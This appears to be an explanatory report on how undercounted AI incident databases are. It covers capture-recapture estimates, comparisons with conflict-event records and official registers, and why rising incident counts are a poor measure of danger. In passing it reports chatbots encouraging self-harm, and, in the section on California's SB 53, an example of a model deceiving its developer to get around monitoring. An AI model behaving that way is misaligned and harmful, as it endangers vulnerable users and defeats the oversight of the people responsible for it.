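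| | All incidents | First list | Second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Barely covered | 1,800 | 180 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 500 | 100 |

The bottom row has the same list sizes and overlap as before, so the formula gives 1,500, which is 500 too few. The widely covered incidents are a tenth of the total but account for 60 of the 100 matches, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately gives the correct figures, 200 and 1,800. In practice, nobody knows exactly how newsworthy each incident was, but splitting incidents by country, type of harm or number of victims would remove some of the error.

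The opposite error, overestimating the total, can occur when the lists have different specialities. A list from English-language news and one from Chinese-language news might share very few incidents because they cover different countries, not because both miss most of what happens. The estimated total would then be far too high.

Splitting the data cannot correct for incidents that have no chance of appearing on either list. If no journalist hears about a biased credit-scoring model, for example, neither of two news-based lists will include it. An estimate from those lists is therefore closer to the number of incidents that could have made the news than to the total number that occurred.

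The chatbot cases that Mengesha and colleagues studied show how wide this gap can be. For 2025, they found six individual American cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AIID and three in AIM. If all three were also among the AIID's six, the formula would give a total of six, implying that the AIID had missed none. Yet the same team, extrapolating from figures published by OpenAI, estimates that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million American conversations that year. Most of those conversations did not end in a death or a lawsuit, so newspapers had no reason to report them individually. Neither figure is wrong, but someone who wanted to know how often chatbots respond badly would learn almost nothing from the overlap between the databases.

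### How much the AI incident databases share

A brief search found no published capture-recapture estimates of AI incidents. Epidemiologists use the method to correct counts of disease. Mengesha and colleagues borrow other ideas from epidemiology, but they treat the number of incidents in the databases as a minimum and estimate the total in other ways.

DISC comes closest to supplying the necessary numbers. Of its 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and the other 6,129 are only in AIM. The missing number is how many of the 2,872 are also in AIM. The answer makes an enormous difference:

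| Share of the 2,872 that AIM also has | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 27,400 |
| 50% | about 15,100 |
| 75% | about 11,000 |

In the middle row, AIM would have 1,436 shared incidents and 6,129 of its own, or 7,565 altogether. If that were half of all incidents, the total would be 15,130. Anyone with DISC's released records could calculate the real share if each incident lists all the database entries it came from.

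That estimate would still be hard to interpret. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to treat doubtful matches as separate incidents, which reduces the measured overlap and makes the estimated total too high. AIM's listing of later lawsuits as separate incidents also raises the estimate, while the databases' shared preference for newsworthy cases lowers it. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured any of them. RiskNet's 54,386 incidents exceed every total in the table. If at least a third of them are distinct incidents that meet DISC's rules, the two lower estimates are too small.

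The databases are likely to overlap too much. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. AIAAIC has also submitted incidents directly to the AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the two databases in May 2024 for *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* and found that 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents came from AIAAIC.

This copying probably has little effect on the estimate. AIAAIC had 905 incidents at the time. Suppose the two databases shared 200 incidents apart from the 25 copied ones. Without the copied incidents, the estimate would be 905 × 632 / 200, or about 2,860. With them, it would be 905 × 657 / 225, or about 2,640, which is 8% lower. Shared reading habits are a bigger concern. The Guardian, The Verge and *The New York Times* supplied the most reports to the AIID, and nearly half of AIAAIC's incidents were in the United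 States. Four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, so an incident's chance of inclusion also depends on what they read.

Matching entries between the two databases is also difficult. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields in common: the identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. The identifiers differ between the databases, and the dates may refer to different stages of the same incident. AIAAIC also includes an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, which would not be an incident under the OECD's definition. Such entries would have to be removed before counting the overlap.

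### 600 labour incidents against 57

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, compared how two databases cover harm to workers. AIM had 600 incidents and the AIID had 57. It would be easy to conclude that the AIID misses nine out of ten labour incidents, but the two searches were very different:

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Place and period | United States, January 2023 to August 2024 | whole database, to August 2024 |
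| How Ledford found incidents | AIM's automatic label for affected workers | seven keyword searches, then reading the results |
| Harm that had not yet happened | included | excluded |
| Incidents | 600 | 57 |

AIM marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats, which leaves about 390. AIM's label for workers also covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure at an AI company, whereas Ledford excluded the internal affairs of AI companies from the AIID set. Some of the 600 are probably duplicates, since AIM often makes new entries for later coverage of the same event, and the Hollywood strikes over AI stayed in the news for months.

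Other differences made the gap look smaller than it would in a fair comparison. The AIID search covered every country and year, so a search limited to the United States since 2023 would have found fewer than 57 incidents. The keyword searches could have missed relevant incidents, such as one reported in an article about an injured warehouse worker that used none of the seven search terms. They also returned irrelevant ones. All six matches for "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 for "compensation" were.

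AIM therefore probably has more material on American workers, but the ratio of 600 to 57 doesn't measure what the AIID misses. Ledford did not match the two sets, so the overlap that the formula needs is unknown. A fairer test would take American incidents from the same 19 months, have the same people decide which ones had harmed workers, remove duplicates and count the matches. It would take some weeks, mostly because someone would have to read the 600 AIM entries.

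### Extra lists and models

Two lists alone offer no way to tell whether they overlap more than independent lists would. A third list allows a partial check. Suppose a third list has 400 incidents, and the first two still have 300 and 500, with 100 in common:

| | On the third list | Not on the third list |
|---|---|---|
| On both of the first two | 50 | 50 |
| On the first only | 50 | 150 |
| On the second only | 100 | 300 |
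| On neither of the first two | 200 | 1,800 (estimated) |

The third list can be used to test the two-list formula. Of its 400 incidents, the formula predicts that 50 × 100 / 50 = 100 are on neither of the first two lists, but the actual number is 200, twice as many. Among incidents not on the third list, the formula predicts that 150 × 300 / 50 = 900 are on neither of the first two. If that is also half the true number, there are 1,800, and the total is 2,700 instead of the 1,500 estimated from the first two lists alone.

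The National Academies describe log-linear models that extend this kind of calculation and can allow for connections between lists and for incidents having unequal chances of being recorded. These models still need an assumption about the incidents missing from every list. In this example, the assumption is that the first two lists are as closely connected among incidents missing from the third list as among those on it. That could easily be false for the most obscure incidents. The estimate of 1,800 is also imprecise, because chance alone could put it anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,200.

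A third news-based list would help less than a list from another kind of source. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) paired a news-based list with official death records, but most AI harms have no comparable official records. Court cases are a more realistic option. The AI Litigation Database already collects lawsuits about AI from complaint to verdict, and it could include a dispute over a hiring algorithm that no newspaper covered. However, lawsuits attract journalists, and people who can't afford a lawyer rarely sue, so court cases would not be fully independent of the news.

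A second list must be compiled without starting from the first. Allmendinger and colleagues searched companies' own securities filings for 1,901 incidents already in DISC and found only 33. This is useful evidence about disclosure, but the 33 cannot serve as a second list, because none of them could be an incident that the databases had missed.

The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM. This would make AIM more complete and could allow capture-recapture within a single database, as long as every record shows which channels found the incident independently. If editors stop looking for an incident in court records once they have a news story about it, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. They should search each channel separately and merge the results afterwards.

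A trial could start with injuries from delivery robots in one country over one year. One team would search local newspapers and another would search court files, without seeing each other's results. The subject is narrow enough that the teams could agree on what counts as an incident and check every match by hand. Even then, if they found 12 and 15 incidents with three in common, the estimated total would be 60, but a fourth match would lower it to 45.

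## Comparing the records with sources that do not come from the news

Two news-based databases can both miss an attack in a village that no reporter visited. Soldiers who come under fire usually file their own report, so a researcher who obtains the military's records can see which attacks the news missed. Demarest and Langer note that such comparisons are rare because researchers seldom have data from outside the news.

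### Military records from Afghanistan

US and Coalition forces in Afghanistan logged attacks in a database called SIGACTS (Significant Activities). The political scientist Nils Weidmann matched its entries for 2008 and 2009 to records that UCDP GED had coded from news reports alone, and summarised the results on the research site Good Authority. The 1,077 matched pairs were all deadly clashes between the Taliban and Coalition forces. Soldiers recorded the locations using GPS, so Weidmann treated the SIGACTS locations as correct.

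Only about half of the news-based records gave a location within 15 km of the true one. Errors were larger away from densely populated areas. They were smaller for roadside bombs than for shootings, probably because more people can see the site of a bombing once the danger has passed. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half the cases, and the news-based figures were not consistently too high or too low. Casualty totals for a whole war may therefore be roughly right even though many individual figures are wrong, but a map of which valleys saw the most fighting would be less reliable.

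These results cover only events that appear in both sources. They may also understate location errors, since a record with a badly wrong location is harder to match.

In another article, Weidmann re-examined a comparison of news-based and military records for Afghanistan that had found close agreement. The agreement disappeared at the finer resolutions that studies of local conflict typically use. Protest datasets also agree better by month than by day.

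Missing events mislead researchers most when the factor they are studying also affects which events reach the news. News reports may record more insurgent attacks where there is mobile phone coverage because phones help insurgents to organise, or because witnesses with phones can call journalists. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks. If the press reports 40 in the district with phone coverage and 20 in the other, phones will seem to double the number of attacks.

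*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2015) used a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan to test whether phone coverage increases violence or makes violence more likely to be reported. Weidmann coded which attacks had appeared in the international news and found that those in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when he analyzed only the reported attacks, but it had no effect in the full military data.

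Weidmann also proposes a test that needs no military data. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phone coverage, so if reporting bias explains the apparent effect, the effect should shrink as attacks get deadlier. It did shrink in an earlier analysis of phones and violence in Africa. Similarly, if AI incidents seem more common in English-speaking countries, database users could check whether the gap narrows for incidents in which someone died. A narrower gap would not prove reporting bias, because deaths may have different causes from minor harms.

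### What journalists leave out

Shaver (2022), in *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, compared several news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Whether the news-based datasets missed an event depended on how violent it was, the weapon used, and who attacked whom. The study then repeated the analyses from published articles that had used administrative data, this time with news-based data. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, report that most of the original results could not be recovered.

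The 2023 team also interviewed journalists. One, speaking about the war in Iraq, said that ten Iraqi deaths would not be worth a story in *The New York Times*. Another said that "all lives are not considered equal in the eyes of journalists".

News agencies cover some events only with photographs or video. For a month starting in May 2023, Shaver and colleagues monitored the Associated Press's plans for covering protests and similar events. Of 65 planned events, the agency intended to cover 25 with photographs or video but no text. Datasets coded from articles would miss those 25.

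### Rights violations in Colombia

In Colombia the outside record comes from the Centro de Investigación y Educación Popular (CINEP), which has documented the conflict for more than 40 years. Its archive combines national and regional newspapers with victims' testimony, government sources and reports by non-governmental organisations. CINEP therefore relies partly on the press, but it covers the conflict much more fully than the international newswires that ICEWS and UCDP GED mainly use.

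Political scientists tested ICEWS and GED against the CINEP archive on violence against civilians by the FARC rebels from 2002 to 2009. For each of 1,116 municipalities, they checked whether each source had at least one such event. ICEWS matched CINEP in 73.4% of municipalities, and GED matched CINEP in 78.5%. Kappa was only between 0.20 and 0.40 for both datasets, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in more than half of the municipalities. Both datasets appeared to miss violence especially in the west and south.

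This test is lenient because it counts a municipality with 50 attacks as correct if the dataset has one of them. It still allows a fair comparison between human and machine coding, which performed about equally well. ICEWS draws on more sources and finds more events, while GED's human coders locate events more accurately, and these advantages roughly offset each other.

Earlier research had suggested that event data get worse far from large cities. The researchers chose ten municipalities with repeated attacks, five near Bogotá and five far from it. Both datasets did slightly better in the remote ones, but ten places are too few to show whether distance affects the data. A statistical model of all 1,116 municipalities linked missing events to a municipality's population and the ruggedness of its terrain. Rugged terrain, like poor phone coverage, may make it harder for news to get out.

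### Correcting for events that the sources missed

An analyst without an outside archive can sometimes estimate the missing events from how news sources overlap. *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2016) proposes a model for data that record whether each place had an event in a given month. A missed event is recorded as a "no" when it should be a "yes", an error statisticians call misclassification.

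*F* is the probability that an event happens, and α₁ and α₂ are the probabilities that the first and second source miss an event that happened. The last column below gives an invented example with 1,000 district-months, where *F* is 0.30, α₁ is 0.4 and α₂ is 0.5.

| Which sources report an event | Probability | District-months |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)*F* | 90 |
| Only the first | (1 − α₁)α₂*F* | 90 |
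| Only the second | α₁(1 − α₂)*F* | 60 |
| Neither | 1 − *F* + α₁α₂*F* | 760 |

Violence occurred in 300 district-months, but the two sources together record it in only 240. The other 60 are among the 760 that look peaceful. The model estimates *F* and the two error rates from the last column. Without other data, it gives the same answer as capture-recapture, 180 × 150 / 90 = 300. Its advantage is that *F*, α₁ and α₂ can each depend on other variables. For example, an analyst can let phone coverage affect both the violence and the reporting, and estimate the two effects separately.

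Ignoring missing events can bias the estimated effect of a factor. Cook and colleagues simulated data in which one source misclassified about 35% of cases and the other about 20%, and the errors were related to the factor under study. The confidence intervals from a standard model never contained the true effect. Pooling the two sources reduces the number of missed events but does not remove the bias.

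Like capture-recapture, the model requires independent sources, but they need to be independent only after it accounts for the factors it includes. Both methods miss events that no source could have reported. The model also requires that neither source report events that did not happen. GDELT's protest records clearly fail that condition, and AI incident records would need careful checking before the model was used on them.

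### How an AI harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and an entry in a public AI incident database. Take a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm:

1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice, and often only the user sees the conversation.
2. **Attribution.** The user or a relative has to recognise the chatbot's replies as a failure of the system.
3. **Recording.** Someone has to keep a copy of the conversation.
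4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist.
5. **Capture.** A volunteer or AIM's software has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope.** The case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter compound. If 70% of one kind of harm and 50% of another get through each of six filters, about 12% of the first kind and less than 2% of the second end up in the database. An analyst who compared the two by counting records would exaggerate the first about sevenfold relative to the second.

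Companies' own monitoring does not detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research finding that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. Those failures occurred inside a provider's own systems, and a provider is even less likely to notice when its chatbot's advice harms someone at home.

Even among harms that reach the database, one harm does not always produce one record. The AIID's 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 together represent more than 10,000 harms, and six of them do not describe an individual person. Three of those six describe safety tests that provoked harmful replies. The other three describe general concerns, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

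### Official registers that could serve as a check

A register could do for AI incidents what military records did for Afghanistan if people had to report every incident of a certain kind, whether or not it interested the press. Several registers come close in some respects:

| Register | What it covers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | crashes above a threshold of harm | individual reports, some with details withheld |
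| US medical device reports | deaths, injuries and malfunctions | individual reports |
| Court filings | disputes that reach a court | most filings |
| FBI fraud complaints | complaints from victims | yearly totals |
| Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act | serious harm from high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | no duty to publish |
| Reports under California's SB 53 | critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers | no duty to publish individual reports |

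The crash reports are the most promising source for this comparison. Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The criteria include specified property damage, an airbag deployment and a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the device reports. They could help with AI software that reads medical scans, although a researcher would first have to work out which devices use AI. They would not help with the chatbot cases, because the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

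Court filings overlap with the incident databases, because AIID volunteers submit some of them. A list based on legal cases can also be shorter than the database it is meant to check. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has documented two wrongful arrests in 2022 after facial recognition errors. Mengesha and colleagues' language model found six in the AIID for the same year, though it may have counted some that the ACLU's lawyers would not.

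In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The AIID had 21 matching records of deepfake investment scams for that year. The FBI's complaints are also incomplete, since older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, the complaints would leave out about 19 in 20 victims.

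According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15. However, the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so a full set of reports may not be available for some time.

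California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, would never make the news without a leak. The state's emergency office is to produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but nobody could match a summary to individual records. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

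### Matching robotaxi crashes to incident records

The crash reports would allow a test much like Weidmann's. Mengesha and colleagues used them to count crashes, with 537 for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but did not match them to entries in the AIID or AIM. A small team could do so:

1. Merge reports of the same crash, since several companies may report it and may later file corrections.
2. Keep only crashes that injured someone. Much of the register concerns property damage, which an editor might reasonably leave out of an incident database.
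3. Match each crash to AIID and AIM entries by date, city and company, with two people checking every match.
4. Search local and national news for each crash that has no match.

The last step would show whether incidents are missing because the press didn't report them or because the AIID didn't record them. In a hypothetical case where 200 crashes injure someone, the press reports 30 of them and the AIID has 12 of those 30, source coverage is 0.15 (30/200), coding recall is 0.40 (12/30) and real-world recall is 0.06 (12/200). The team could also test whether crashes were more likely to appear if they happened in San Francisco, caused severe injuries or involved a well-known company.

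The register also has gaps. Companies report their own crashes, and their initial reports may be incomplete. *Strategic Reporting*, by Gibilisco and Steinberg, models governments that decide whether to admit to illegitimate violence when a non-governmental organisation might investigate. A company that expects the police or a passenger to report a crash faces a similar choice. The order also covers crashes regardless of fault, so the team would have to decide whether a crash in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind belongs in an AI incident database. The register would not include a robotaxi running a red light without hitting anything.

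The results would not extend far beyond vehicles. A crash happens in public at a known time, and the police may attend. If the databases missed most robotaxi injuries, they would probably miss an even larger share of the harm from biased hiring software, but a nearly complete record of the injuries would be little evidence that they also record most of that harm.

### Why rising counts do not show rising danger

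The number of recorded AI incidents is growing quickly. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in AIM earlier in 2026. By the start of December, the OECD's total was about 19,533, or 34% more. That total includes entries in which nothing has yet gone wrong, such as one from 1 December about warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset values.

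A count of records depends on three things:

recorded incidents = share recorded × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The number of recorded incidents can double because journalists pay more attention, because twice as many people use AI, which increases exposure, or because the systems have become twice as dangerous. GDELT's event counts can similarly rise with news coverage because its set of sources keeps growing.

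The OECD has tried to allow for the growth in news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. AIM's web page now states that the share has fallen. This is evidence that incidents are not taking over the news about AI. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of exposure, because more stories about stock prices would lower the share of incidents without making anyone safer.

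The OECD's February 2026 report on trends compares themes by their share of coverage, which has a similar drawback. If privacy incidents rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would halve while their number grew by 50%.

Measuring exposure directly can reverse an apparent trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

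The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the team scaled it up from Waymo's published totals using two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%. With only one of these estimates, the 2025 rate would be roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still well below 9.4. Part of the fall may come from NHTSA's amendment of the order in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report some crashes with only minor property damage.

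The same team's figures for American conversations about self-harm show how far the possible measures can diverge:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms those records represent | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm with a chatbot | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
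| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The last three rows rest mainly on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it tested how often its models responded badly. From those tests, Mengesha and colleagues infer a bad response rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They apply these rates to every chatbot used in the US.

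OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so the rates for ordinary conversations are probably lower and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million too high. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. The team's model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, which is weak evidence that chatbots became safer. The figures are much stronger evidence that the sixfold rise in records does not measure the danger per conversation.

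### When a trend survives a biased source

A defender of incident counts can reply that they still show trends correctly if their bias is stable. If a database always records 2% of incidents, an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 incidents will appear as an increase from 20 to 40. The counts are far too low, but they correctly show that incidents doubled. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for their own estimates, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

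The argument is sound, but it only supports comparisons over short periods in which the sources, software and definitions stay the same. A chart of AIM's data that spans the OECD's change of method in November 2024 does not meet those conditions, and neither does a count of harms that jumps because OpenAI published a total for the first time.

Even if a database records a constant share of each kind of harm, its total can misstate the trend when the mix of harms changes. Suppose it records half of all robotaxi injuries and 1% of biased lending decisions. With 100 injuries and 1,000 biased decisions, it has 60 records. If the biased decisions double and the injuries stay the same, it has 70 records, an increase of 17%, while the number of harms has increased by 91%.

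Journalists can also lose interest in events as they become familiar. A reporter who covered Burkina Faso told Shaver and colleagues that attacks on the security forces no longer made international headlines because they happened so often. Coverage of AI incidents could decline in the same way. The first chatbot to insult a customer was news around the world, but the thousandth may not get an article. The number of recorded insults could then level off while the actual number keeps growing.
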